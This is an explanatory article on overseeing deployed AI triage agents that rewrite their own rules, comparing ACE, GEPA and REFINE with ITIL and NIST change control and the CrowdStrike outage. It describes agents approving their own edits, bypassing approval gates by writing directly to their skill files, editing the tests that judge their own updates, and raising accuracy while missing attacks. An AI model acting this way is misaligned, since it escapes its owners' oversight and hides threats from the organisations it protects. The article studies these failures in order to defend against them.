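# Overseeing deployed AI agents that rewrite their own operating rules and playbooks

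## How a deployed agent comes to edit its own rules

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and calls software tools. Its behavior comes partly from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and partly from its operating rules. These rules are everything outside the weights that steers the agent, including instructions, written procedures, stored lessons from earlier tasks, thresholds and tool settings. They are part of the agent's harness, the software and text around a model that turn it into an agent. A rule change is any addition, edit or deletion in the operating rules, whoever makes it.

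A developer can edit an agent's rules by hand, test them, and release a new version. Some agents now revise their own operating rules while deployed, based on what happened in earlier tasks, and often no person approves each revision. Researchers call these agents self-evolving. Security operations is the leading case because alerts arrive by the thousand and analysts already record verdicts on them, so an agent has plenty of material to base its revisions on.

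### Alerts, playbooks and skills

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to security alerts. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American not-for-profit research company MITRE, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting incidents. Much of the work starts with a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, software that gathers logs from across a network, applies rules and filters to them, and raises an alert when something looks unusual. Analysts then decide whether an attack is under way, dismissing the harmless alerts and escalating the rest, a process they call triage.

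Security teams usually receive more alerts than their analysts can review. A mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each, according to SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the company TandemTrace. The arithmetic holds for eight-hour shifts without breaks, but it assumes that every alert needs the same amount of time. Under such a load, analysts begin to overlook real incidents, a problem called alert fatigue.

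One way to handle the volume is SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), software that runs playbooks across security tools. A playbook is a written or coded procedure for what to do when a given event occurs. In *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the Australian government and its partner agencies give an example of such a response, which is isolating the source of the event in the network. A playbook for stolen credentials might run the same steps each time: quarantine a laptop, revoke the user's credentials, then open a ticket.

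Playbooks also change, but the security industry has established practices for changing them. The practitioners' edition of *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* calls for a named System Owner who authorises changes to the platform. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a standard format for sharing playbooks, allows only a playbook's creator to issue a new version. Anyone else who alters the playbook must publish it under a new identifier and should record which playbook it came from. The creator may be a person, an organisation or an instance of a tool, so the standard does not guarantee that a human has looked at a new version.

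An agent can instead work from a skill, which Chen, Long and Wang (2026) describe as a structured document of judgment rules, reasoning steps and instructions for using tools. They tested their triage system, *REFINE*, on alerts from a large company's security operations center (SOC). Its skill has sections for core principles, triage strategy, lessons from experience and edge cases. The agent loads the skill, reads an alert, looks up the evidence the skill requires and suggests either dismissing or escalating the alert.

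A SOAR platform executes a playbook literally, whereas a language model interprets a skill. The model can therefore handle alerts that the skill's author didn't foresee, but it can also apply a sentence more widely than the author meant. Chen and colleagues observe that a single edit to the text often changes the share of threats caught abruptly. It is therefore hard to predict a rule change's effect by reading it.

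Skills also go out of date, because what deserves escalation depends on a company's assets, business and appetite for risk, all of which change. Chen and colleagues give the example of a known sign of attack that once needed a person's attention. After the company blocks it at the edge of its network, the same alert is a false alarm. Somebody has to keep rewriting the skill, and that job passes to the agent.

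Commercial products already do some of this. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent classifies alerts without step-by-step human input and accepts corrections for some alert types. An analyst who disagrees reclassifies the alert and leaves a comment in ordinary language, which Microsoft says the agent uses to refine later decisions. In a survey with 444 qualified responses, SANS (2026) found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

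### The revision loop

In an invented example, a company keeps its backup machines in their own subnet, a section of the network with its own range of addresses. Every night one backup server logs in to the company's other servers to copy their files, and a detection rule wrongly flags the burst of logins as credential theft. The alert goes to a triage agent.

When a credential-theft alert arrives, the agent loads its skill, checks the logs and escalates the alert because one account has opened dozens of machines in a few minutes. An analyst gives feedback by dismissing the alert as a harmless backup job. After two weeks of the same alert and the same verdict, the agent reflects by having a language model read the record of its reasoning alongside the analysts' verdicts and look for the cause of the errors. The agent then proposes a one-line edit, "close credential-theft alerts from the backup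 subnet", and stores it in its skill. When the next such alert arrives, the agent loads the updated skill and closes the alert.

Every verdict so far supports the rule, but all of them concern one server doing one job at night, while the rule covers every machine in the subnet at any hour. An intruder who takes over any of those machines can steal credentials there, and the agent will close the alert. The mistake is also hard to discover, because no analyst looks at an alert after the agent closes it, so no verdict comes back to contradict the rule. To address this, Chen and colleagues check a sample of closed alerts, and a single missed threat triggers a new round of revision. They acknowledge that such a check finds the damage only afterwards.

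Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write the loop as a function:

Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

Π stands for the agent as it is now, τ for its trajectory (what it observed and did), r for the feedback, and Π′ for the agent afterwards. Π has four components: the architecture Γ, which fixes how control passes from step to step; the underlying model ψ; the context C (prompts and memory); and the set of tools W. In the backup example, τ is two weeks of logged triage, r is the run of dismissals, and Π′ differs from Π by one line in C. The function then repeats, with Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ). Each version is the starting point for the next and determines which alerts reach an analyst, so a bad rule can shape the feedback the agent uses for later revisions.

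Definitions of a self-evolving agent differ. Gao and colleagues require updates that come from experience and have a lasting effect on behaviour, and they treat full autonomy as an aspiration more than the current norm. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, count an agent only if it decides when and what to change without human approval at each step. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) in some cases counts edits made by the acting model but not those made by a separate fixed model. That last distinction matters little for oversight, because a bad rule leads the agent to close the same alerts whichever model wrote it.

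Almost any part of an agent can change this way, and reviewers can see more of the change in some parts than in others.

| Part | Example in a triage agent | What a reviewer can see of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The skill's triage strategy | The wording before and after |
| Memory | A stored lesson about the backup job | The new entry and, with a good log, the cases behind it |
| Tools | A script that looks up who owns a server | Code to read and run against tests |
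| Workflow | A second check before the agent closes an alert | The altered sequence of steps |
| Weights | Further training on past verdicts | Different numbers, with no readable account of what they do |

A reviewer can compare two versions of a text, find the line that differs and delete it. Lin, Deng and colleagues call such edits discrete and reversible, and hold that nobody can precisely roll back a change to weights. An operator who kept a copy of the old weights can restore the whole model, but removing one lesson while keeping the others is hard. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise regard weight updates as opaque and difficult to govern. Even a readable rule leaves out a good deal, though. A reviewer can't tell from the backup rule how many machines are in that subnet or what else they do.

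### ACE and GEPA: two ways of writing the edits

The reflecting and proposing steps can take different forms. *Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), divides the work among three roles filled by language models. A Generator attempts the task and marks which stored items helped or misled it. A Reflector studies the attempt and its outcome and draws lessons. A Curator turns the lessons into short entries, which ordinary code, not a language model, merges into the stored text. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed, and a clean-up step removes redundant entries. Zhang and colleagues call the whole text a playbook, though it is more like a growing list of lessons than the procedures a SOAR platform runs.

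Small edits are meant to prevent a failure called context collapse. In one run of an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model rewrote its entire stored text at every step. At step 60, the text held 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and accuracy was 66.7% on AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in everyday applications such as email. At the next step, the model cut the text to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same agent scored with no adaptation. An agent that rewrites all its rules at once can evidently lose most of them in a single step, including any that someone added for safety.

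ACE can run on a training set before deployment, or during service, where the agent updates its text after each case. In service, the results depend heavily on the feedback available. Without access to correct answers, ACE running in service raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.5%, because the agent could see whether its programs ran or failed. On FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial filings, the same procedure without correct answers lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. A SOC probably falls between these two cases. Its analysts supply verdicts, but Chen and colleagues caution that these reflect one company's tolerance for risk, not a universal standard of truth.

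*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats revision as a search among competing prompts while the model's weights stay fixed. GEPA runs a prompt on a small batch of training cases, and a scoring function returns a score and any comments, such as an error message. A reflection model reads all this and rewrites the prompt. GEPA then runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score improves, GEPA adds the new prompt to a pool of candidates, records which prompt it came from, and scores it on a second set of cases.

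GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one case in the second set, excluding any that another prompt dominates across the cases. It chooses among these at random, favoring prompts that lead on more cases. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore still be chosen if it does well on a difficult case. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the second set.

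One prompt for writing search queries grew from a single line to a page of advice, including a worked example about the population of the Madeira archipelago, presumably left over from a training case. The backup rule is likewise a general instruction derived from a few particular cases.

GEPA tests each edit before keeping it. ACE has no such validation loop, which Zhang and colleagues give as one reason it costs less to run. But GEPA's test measures the average score, and in triage a prompt can raise its average while missing more attacks if it closes enough harmless alerts. GEPA also uses its second set of cases to choose the winning prompt, so that set is not held-out data, meaning cases kept away from the process that writes and selects rule changes. Both methods missed true threats when Chen and colleagues tried them on real alerts.

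### Proposing, approving and putting in force

In the backup example the agent proposed a rule, approved it and put it in force in one stroke. Writing the line into the skill accomplished all three. Lin, Lu and colleagues pull these acts apart in A-Evolve, their framework for self-revising systems. The system first produces a candidate update, Δ. A gate then returns a decision, c, which is either 1 or 0, and the system applies the update only when c is 1. In the notation used above:

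Π′ = Apply(Π, Δ) if c = 1, and Π′ = Π if c = 0

Oversight largely means deciding who holds each of these powers. Proposing is the safest to give the agent, because a proposed rule closes no alerts unless someone adopts it. In a SOC that follows the Australian guidance, an analyst could ask for the backup rule, but the System Owner would have to authorise it. The owner might well agree to a narrower version, limited to the one server, the one account and the hours of the backup job.

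A product can collect feedback from analysts without having anyone approve the rules its agent writes from that feedback. The analysts in the example correctly judged a series of single alerts, but none of them saw the rule the agent drew from their verdicts or agreed that it should apply to the rest of the subnet.

The owner needs to control deployment as well as approval, because an agent that can write directly to the file it loads at the start of each task can bypass the approval gate and use rules the owner has rejected. A-Evolve makes the stored rules read-only while the agent is working on a task and confines edits to a separate phase. The approval gate may be a set of automated tests or a human reviewer. Lin, Lu and colleagues also let the system edit the tests, which weakens the design because an agent that can rewrite the tests for its own proposals can indirectly approve them.

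These divisions matter more for a self-revising agent than for a fixed one because a review at launch covers only Π₀, the version that existed that day. Suppose the company had tested its triage agent thoroughly before launch, with simulated credential theft on the backup machines, and the agent had caught every attempt. That result would hold only until the night the agent stored its new line. No reviewer could have examined the line at launch because the alerts that led to it had not yet happened. Self-revision can also erode the original agent's safety behaviour. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this effect misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*.

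When a company launches an agent, it could also try to review how the agent will revise itself and approve in advance the kinds of change it may make. Lin, Deng and colleagues' definition permits this, since it allows human designers to set limits on how the agent revises itself. The approach works only if the agent cannot change those limits. Lin, Deng and colleagues point out that parts of the update function f can be components of the agent, in which case the agent can change how it revises itself. Freezing the rules on launch day would avoid that problem, but the skill would become more outdated as the network it protects changes.

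## What the record of human change control shows

People write bad rules too, and IT departments have spent decades developing routines to catch them, known as change control. At a large company, an engineer who wants to change a firewall setting or a detection rule usually has to describe the change, show that someone has tested it, get approval from a colleague or a committee, and keep the old version. Only some of these steps would have stopped the triage agent's backup rule.

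### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Much of the vocabulary of change control comes from ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services. ITIL sorts changes by how much scrutiny they need. A standard change is routine, low-risk and authorised in advance by the organisation. Atlassian's *ITSM for high-velocity teams* gives two examples, adding memory and replacing a failing router with an identical one. Metro State's *Change Management*, a guide from an American university, requires a standard change to have a defined trigger, documented and proven steps, and advance authority. An engineer can then repeat the change without a new assessment.

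A normal change, such as replacing a company's email system, goes through scheduling, assessment and authorisation every time, and riskier changes get more assessment. An emergency change has to go in as soon as possible, for instance to end a major outage.

Many organisations have a change advisory board, a group from several departments, review risky changes before anyone carries them out. ITIL 4 reduced the board's role and renamed change management "change enablement", which ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* explains as a move away from gatekeeping and towards faster, safer change. ITIL 4 also encourages organisations to hand decisions to peer reviewers or automated tests. In Metro State's *Change Enablement*, which follows ITIL 4, a designated "change authority" approves changes and the board may offer expert advice. ITIL v5 Compass, an unofficial guide to the newest version,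 still lists standard, normal and emergency changes.

A pre-approved change belongs to a type that has been authorised in advance, within stated limits and with a stated test. Swapping identical routers suits pre-approval because it has much the same effect each time. An agent's edits are also small, frequent and alike in form, but a new line in a skill can have almost any effect. "Close credential-theft alerts from the backup subnet" and "close them from this one server between one and three in the morning" are the same kind of edit to the same file, but the first applies to a whole subnet at all hours. For an agent, the limits would have to describe what the new rule does, such as how many machines it covers and whether it closes alerts or escalates them.

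### NIST's configuration controls

ITIL is voluntary. US federal agencies also work from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Configuration Management*, from FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, contains the text of the catalogue's controls on system changes. These controls depend on a baseline, the approved version of a configuration, which staff compare with later versions.

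| Control | What the organisation has to do | Applied to a triage agent's skill |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2 | Keep a current baseline under control and review it | Hold one approved text of the skill |
| CM-2(3) | Keep earlier baselines to support rollback | Store the previous approved texts |
| CM-3 | Review each controlled change, decide on it and keep a record | Treat every edit as a proposal with a written outcome |
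| CM-3(1) | Use software that blocks a change until approval arrives | Hold the agent's edit until the owner consents |
| CM-4(1) | Analyse changes in a separate test environment first | Try the edit on a copy of the agent |
| CM-5 | Restrict who can make changes | Deny the agent write access to the skill it loads |
| CM-5(4) | Enforce dual authorisation for chosen parts of the system | Ask for a second signature on any rule that closes alerts |

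Few systems have to meet all of these. CM-2 applies to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but CM-3 applies only to moderate and high, as CSF Tools' *CM* shows. FedRAMP asks for automatic blocking only in Class D, its most demanding class, and doesn't ask for dual authorisation in any class. But the controls cover more than hardware and settings. The discussion of CM-3 in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* includes changes to operational procedures. A SOAR playbook is clearly an operational procedure, and an agent's skill probably is too.

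NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011, updated 2019) explains how to run the controls day to day. If an analyst had requested the backup rule under this process, the organisation would have recorded the request and checked whether the change was exempt or pre-approved. If it was neither, staff who knew the system technically would have analysed its effect on security and then tested it. A configuration control board, NIST's counterpart to the advisory board, would have approved or refused it. If the board approved it, authorised staff would have put the rule in place, verified that it worked as approved, and closed the request. The security analysis is the step most likely to have exposed the flaw, because an engineer would have had reason to look up which other machines were in the backup subnet.

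The board can have as few as two members for a small or low-impact system, while a high-impact system may call for three or more. NIST wants at least one authorised person independent of the requester to vet each change, so that no administrator or developer can both propose and approve one. Vendors may advise the board but not vote. Under that rule, the company that sells a triage agent could explain what an edit does but could not approve it for the customer.

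NIST also notes that without access restrictions, people can make changes outside the process. An agent with write access to its own skill can do the same. The tools that check a configuration should be under the same control as the configuration, because a faulty check can pass a bad setting. A-Evolve, which lets a system edit the tests for its own updates, would not meet that condition. In an emergency, staff can act first, but the board must still review the change as soon as practical.

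### Detecting drift

This effort is wasted if the rules in force are no longer the ones the board approved. To detect such drift from the baseline, organisations declare the desired state, read the actual state with a scanning tool, and compare the two. If they find a difference, they either correct the system or accept the difference and update the baseline.

When a scan finds a difference between a machine and its recorded baseline, it may have found an unwanted change or an outdated record. NIST gives an example of each. In the first, a new tool changes browser settings on a few workstations and exposes them to attack. A scan finds the altered settings, and staff can restore the old ones. In the second, a technician installs a patch but forgets to update the baseline, so the scan flags a machine that is fine. To tell such cases apart, staff check who made the change, whether it happened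 in a scheduled maintenance window, and whether it matches an approved request. NIST prefers automated correction because software can act as soon as it finds an unauthorised change.

The same check would work well on a skill. A program outside the agent's reach could compare the skill with the approved text every hour. If the agent had added the backup rule without permission, the program would find the extra line and could restore the old version without needing to understand the rule.

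But the comparison tests only whether two texts match, so it can't detect a mistake that the owner authorised. If the owner had approved the broad version of the rule, the skill and the baseline would be identical, and the scans would find no difference while the agent closed alerts about stolen credentials. The comparison also misses changes in the facts that a rule describes, a problem that affects agents' rule files too. If the company moved its payroll servers into the backup subnet, the rule would become far more dangerous even though its text stayed the same.

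Drift detection is also harder to apply to an agent that is allowed to revise itself, because every revision departs from the baseline. If the program restores the approved text each time, the agent cannot learn anything, but if it accepts each new version as the baseline, the check becomes meaningless. In NIST's scheme, a new baseline implies that someone has approved all the changes since the last one. Someone therefore still has to decide which revisions to approve before drift detection can enforce that decision.

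### Does outside approval help?

The best-known evidence on approval comes from surveys of people who build and run software. More than 9,200 people answered a Puppet Labs survey in 2014, according to Microsoft's *Happy happier DevOps*. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014), written by one of the researchers, reports that, compared with peer review, approval from an external body such as a change advisory board slowed delivery significantly and did almost nothing to improve stability.

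For *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 respondents. It asked how often they release software, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how long they need to restore service after an incident, and what share of their changes degrade service and need repair. DORA used the answers to sort respondents into elite, high, medium and low performers. The low performers released software between once a month and once every six months, and typically reported that 46–60% of their changes failed. Every other group typically reported 0–15%.

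In DORA's survey, respondents whose organisations required an external body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals may increase failures by slowing the process, which leads teams to release larger batches less often, and larger batches fail more. Respondents who knew what steps would get a change from "submitted" to "accepted" were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

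Low performers made up only 12% of the sample, so even though respondents with formal approval were 2.6 times as likely as everyone else to be low performers, fewer than a third of them were. The data are also self-reported, and a survey of this kind can show that formal approval and poor performance occur together, but not that one causes the other. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If troubled organisations are the ones that set up approval boards, the boards could be doing some good and still be associated with poor results. Size may matter too, since DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and it thinks heavyweight processes are part of the reason. The data can't establish DORA's conclusion that more approval will make things worse.

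The 2014 evidence is also less clear than the announcement suggests. DORA's 2019 summary describes heavyweight approval in the earlier survey as negatively correlated with failure rates. Read literally, that would mean heavier approval went with fewer failures, but the surrounding argument implies the opposite. A later survey, Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, associates effective change management with more automated testing and much less manual approval. Puppet sells automation software, and its survey has the same difficulty separating cause from effect.

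Even so, these surveys give a SOC little reason to expect that a distant committee will make its changes safer, though they don't support letting authors approve their own work. DORA agrees that nobody should control a change from end to end, and recommends that another team member review it before release. Automated limits can add a further check, such as blocking a change that would raise computing costs past a threshold even if a colleague has approved it. For an agent, outside approval means consent from a person or body that did not propose the rule change and is not controlled by the agent, which could include an analyst on the same shift.

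A harder problem in applying the findings to security is that DORA counts a change as a failure only if it degrades service and needs fixing, which people notice. The backup rule would not degrade service. It would reduce alerts and give analysts more time, so by DORA's measure it would count as a success until somebody discovered the intruder. Also, only 1% of the 2019 respondents worked in information security.

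### The CrowdStrike outage

Security companies have a strong reason to keep approval light, because they need to respond quickly to new attack methods. CrowdStrike had built a fast route with light approval for its Falcon product, whose sensor runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. Part of the sensor is a driver in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

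CrowdStrike released new sensor code slowly. The code went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection content, which describes patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for, went out faster. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a program called the Content Validator checked each new piece before publication. There was no staged rollout. CrowdStrike described the content as "configuration data", as distinct from code.

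CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a February 2024 sensor version that introduced a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism for passing data between programs. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20. This mismatch did no harm for months because all 12 automated test cases and the first four pieces of content that used the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing input.

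On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released two more pieces of content, one of which looked for a specific value in the 21st field. The Content Validator passed that content because it used the same definition, with 21 inputs. Sensors then looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20, read invalid memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. The update went out at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

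Withdrawing the update protected machines that came online afterwards, but it did not repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before the update. Rollback, or restoring an earlier version of the rules, has the same limit for a triage agent. Deleting the backup rule would stop the agent from closing more alerts, but it wouldn't reopen those already closed or remove an intruder who had got in meanwhile. Someone would have to review the closed alerts by hand.

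CrowdStrike says it trusted the July content because the template had passed a stress test in March, the validator had approved the new material, and earlier releases had worked. It had treated the release much like what ITIL calls a standard change, which follows a proven procedure without a full test each time. The procedure was the same as before, but the content was the first to use a field that no test had covered. Similarly, the backup rule applies to machines that none of the analysts' verdicts concerned.

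Running CrowdStrike's new content on a single Windows test machine with the affected sensor would very probably have exposed the fault. Drift detection and human review would not have helped much. The crashed machines held exactly the file that CrowdStrike had released, so comparing them with the baseline would have shown no difference, and a reviewer would have seen an ordinary pattern in a field that the definition listed.

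CrowdStrike's repairs included adding a check to stop the sensor from reading past the end of a list, testing every field with specific values, and testing every new piece of content. It now releases updates to a small group of machines first, then to progressively larger groups, and waits at each stage to watch for trouble so that it can roll back. Customers can also choose when and where to accept updates.

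### When the author is an agent

Most of the bookkeeping carries over to agents unchanged, because it does not depend on whether a person wrote the edit. An organisation can give a skill an owner and a version number, keep the old texts, restrict who may write to the file, and record every decision. NIST already lets organisations place documents and scripts under configuration control alongside machines.

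The number of edits is a bigger obstacle. If a company had 30 agents that each proposed two rule changes a night, reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 20 hours a day, and a board that met weekly would face 420 proposals. The board could save time by approving changes in bundles, but that would make it harder to tell which edit caused a problem, and DORA's findings link larger batches to more failures.

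The US government mostly requires cloud providers to give notice of changes rather than get permission for them. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires providers to report most significant changes within ten business days after finishing them, and to give at least 30 business days' notice before starting changes that alter a service's risk profile. Routine recurring changes need no notice, and FedRAMP acknowledges that they often happen without human intervention. Its examples include updates to firewall rules and endpoint signatures, the patterns that security software uses to recognise threats. CrowdStrike's July release was similar to these updates. FedRAMP expects mature processes to catch the risks in such changes, but an agent that began rewriting its own triage rules last month has no such track record.

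Change control also assumes that the people who make changes are accountable for them. NIST's list of causes of unauthorised changes includes staff who don't know about the process and staff who think it doesn't apply to them, and one of its remedies is training. An operator can add a warning to an agent's instructions, but the agent has no job or reputation at stake, and the warning becomes part of the operating rules, which the agent can rewrite. Responsibility therefore has to rest with whoever approves the change. FedRAMP's change notices must give the approver's name and title, but this is little safeguard if that person approved 60 edits in an afternoon without testing any of them.

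A second AI model could do some of the reviewing, provided the agent cannot alter the reviewer's instructions. The second model might still miss the same errors as the agent. CrowdStrike's validator was a separate check, but it passed the faulty content because it relied on the same template definition as the content. It did not compare that definition with the 20 inputs the sensor code supplied.

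Human change control assumes that a qualified person can work out a change's effect by studying it, and this is the assumption that transfers least well to agents that edit their own rules. It is reasonable for many settings, such as one that closes a network port, but much less so for a skill, because Chen and colleagues saw single edits have abrupt effects. A SOC therefore has to run the edited agent on real cases to learn what the edit does, and those cases have to include attacks that the new rule might hide.

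Staged release helps here only if the SOC checks whether a new rule is hiding attacks. CrowdStrike's new stages are meant to reveal crashes, jumps in false alarms and slow performance, all of which show up in the data sensors send back. A triage rule that hides attacks produces fewer alerts and a shorter queue, which looks like an improvement. While a new rule runs on part of the network, analysts would therefore have to keep reviewing the alerts it closes there, even though the rule was meant to save them that time.

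## Trials on real security alerts

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues at Baidu and East China Normal University published the REFINE trial, the most detailed public test of an agent that rewrites its own triage rules. They used REFINE, ACE and GEPA to write rules from a working SOC's older alerts, then ran the resulting agents on newer ones.

### Four types of alert

Each type of alert belongs to a different stage of an attack. Phishing alerts concern emails that try to trick staff into revealing credentials or clicking a link. Host-process alerts concern programs that behave oddly on a machine, where much of the evidence is in the command line and in which program launched which. NTLM-Hash alerts concern attempts to read stored credentials from a Windows computer's memory, which is similar to the credential theft in the backup example. PROC2_HEYE alerts suggest that an infected machine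 is contacting its attacker.

For each type, the researchers drew 100 alerts from an earlier period, which they call the evolution set, and 150 from a later period for testing. The methods wrote and selected their rules using only the evolution set, so the test alerts were held out. Testing on later alerts also shows how well the rules work as the company changes. The correct answer for each alert is the decision the SOC's analysts made in their daily work.

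Real threats are rare, so the researchers oversampled them. Even so, the number of threats per test set ranged from only five (PROC2_HEYE) to 66 (phishing). Because threats make up a larger share of these sets than of the SOC's live alerts, the trial can measure what share of threats an agent misses, but not how much of a day's queue it would clear.

All the agents ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers also tested with no skill. REFINE, ACE and GEPA could each use up to 1,000 single-alert runs per alert type. The published figures are averages over three runs.

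### Accuracy and recall

ACE and GEPA optimize for accuracy, the share of alerts that the agent gets right. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with ten attacks, an agent that closes everything is 99% accurate. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed attacks equally, but their consequences are very different. If the agent escalates a harmless alert, an analyst loses a few minutes. If it closes an attack, the alert may get no further review and the attack can continue undetected, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 practitioners described a shift in concern from false alarms to missed attacks as they delegate more to language models.

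REFINE therefore treats recall separately. Recall is the share of true threats that the agent escalates, and one minus recall is the missed-threat rate. REFINE looks for the skill S that solves this problem:

maximise Accuracy(S), subject to Recall(S) = 1.0

Once an agent catches every threat, it can raise its accuracy only by closing more harmless alerts, which is the work the SOC wants to hand over.

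Chen and colleagues argue that a simpler design, subtracting a penalty for missed threats from the accuracy score, works badly for written rules because one edit can drop recall from 1.0 to 0.75 with nothing in between. If the penalty is small, the search accepts missed threats to improve accuracy, while a large penalty leads it to settle on escalating every alert.

### How REFINE writes a skill

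In REFINE, a language model first makes one pass over the whole evolution set, looks for what separates threats from harmless alerts, and writes a first skill. The agent triages alerts with that skill. REFINE then draws a batch of five alerts to study, giving priority to missed threats, then false alarms, then correct decisions.

A language model then reads the agent's reasoning on the batch, looks for the causes of the errors and rewrites the skill. It gets up to three rounds per batch, because fixing false alarms often makes the agent miss a threat, which then needs another fix. REFINE accepts a round's output only if recall on the batch does not fall and either recall or accuracy improves. It then takes the most accurate version that caught every threat in the batch, runs it on all 100 alerts, and adds it to a pool of candidates for further revision. If no version caught every threat,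 REFINE abandons the batch. The pool can include skills that miss a threat among the 100 alerts, since one more edit may fix them.

When the budget runs out, REFINE applies an admission gate, a fixed test that a proposed rule change must pass before it takes effect. This gate requires recall of 1.0 on the full evolution set. REFINE deploys the most accurate skill that passes. If none passes, all the alerts go to human analysts, so the SOC loses some automation but avoids using a skill it knows is unsafe. The procedure doesn't require a person to approve the winning skill.

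One run on the NTLM-Hash alerts, with eight threats and 92 harmless alerts, shows why the gate matters. The first skill caught all eight threats but also escalated 44 harmless alerts. The first revision instructed the agent to trust software with certain familiar local features. This raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.86, but the agent missed two of the eight threats. Two further revisions were perfect on their batches of five but had accuracies of only 0.22 and 0.21 on the full set. The search went back to the first skill and eventually found one with an accuracy of 0.94 that missed one threat. The gate rejected it in favour of a skill that scored 0.91 and missed none.

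The gate provided the protection against missed threats. REFINE's internal score, which guides which skill to revise next, would have ranked the rejected skill above the winner, by 267 points to 257. The score gives three points for closing a harmless alert, one for escalating a threat, none for a false alarm, and minus one for a missed threat. Closing a harmless alert therefore earns three points more than escalating it, while catching a threat earns only two points more than missing it.

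### Results on later alerts

The table gives recall followed by accuracy on the later alerts.

| Alert type (threats among 150 alerts) | No skill | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (66) | 0.977 / 0.490 | 0.847 / 0.727 | 0.843 / 0.717 | 1.000 / 0.630 |
| Host-process (60) | 0.773 / 0.720 | 0.490 / 0.730 | 0.580 / 0.753 | 0.807 / 0.777 |
| NTLM-Hash (19) | 0.827 / 0.547 | 0.490 / 0.873 | 0.917 / 0.817 | 1.000 / 0.537 |
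| PROC2_HEYE (5) | 1.000 / 0.887 | 0.933 / 0.987 | 1.000 / 0.990 | 1.000 / 0.983 |

On host-process alerts, the model with no skill missed about 14 of the 60 threats in an average run. It missed about 25 after ACE revised its rules and about 31 after GEPA did, so revision aimed at accuracy was worse than no revision. The same happened with phishing, where ACE and GEPA each missed about ten of 66 threats and the model with no skill missed one or two. GEPA had lower recall than the model with no skill on all four alert types. ACE had higher recall than that model on NTLM-Hash, where it missed one or two of 19 threats compared with three.

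A SOC that tracked only accuracy would have seen all these revisions as improvements. On host-process alerts, ACE's agent closed about 78 of the 90 harmless alerts, compared with 62 for the unrevised model. These 16 or so extra correct closures outnumbered the dozen extra missed attacks, so accuracy rose from 0.720 to 0.753.

REFINE had the best or joint-best recall on every type, but it still missed about 12 of the 60 host-process threats, only two fewer than the unrevised model. Its advantage over ACE and GEPA is much clearer than its advantage over the unrevised model.

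A system can reach perfect recall simply by escalating every alert, which would have given an accuracy of 0.44 on the phishing alerts. REFINE reached 0.630 on the same alerts, closing about 28 of the 84 harmless ones. On NTLM-Hash, it closed about 62 of the 131 harmless alerts, slightly fewer than the unrevised model, but caught the three threats that model missed.

The skill's accuracy on NTLM-Hash alerts was weak mainly because the facts its rules describe had changed. Nearly all the alerts in both periods came from the same detection rule, but the company had since installed new security software, and new employees had brought new applications. Programs that had not appeared in the evolution set caused 87.7% of the harmless alerts in the later period. The skill correctly closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones. As it became outdated,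 it sent more NTLM-Hash alerts to analysts, which is a safer error than the one it made on host-process alerts, where it failed to escalate threats.

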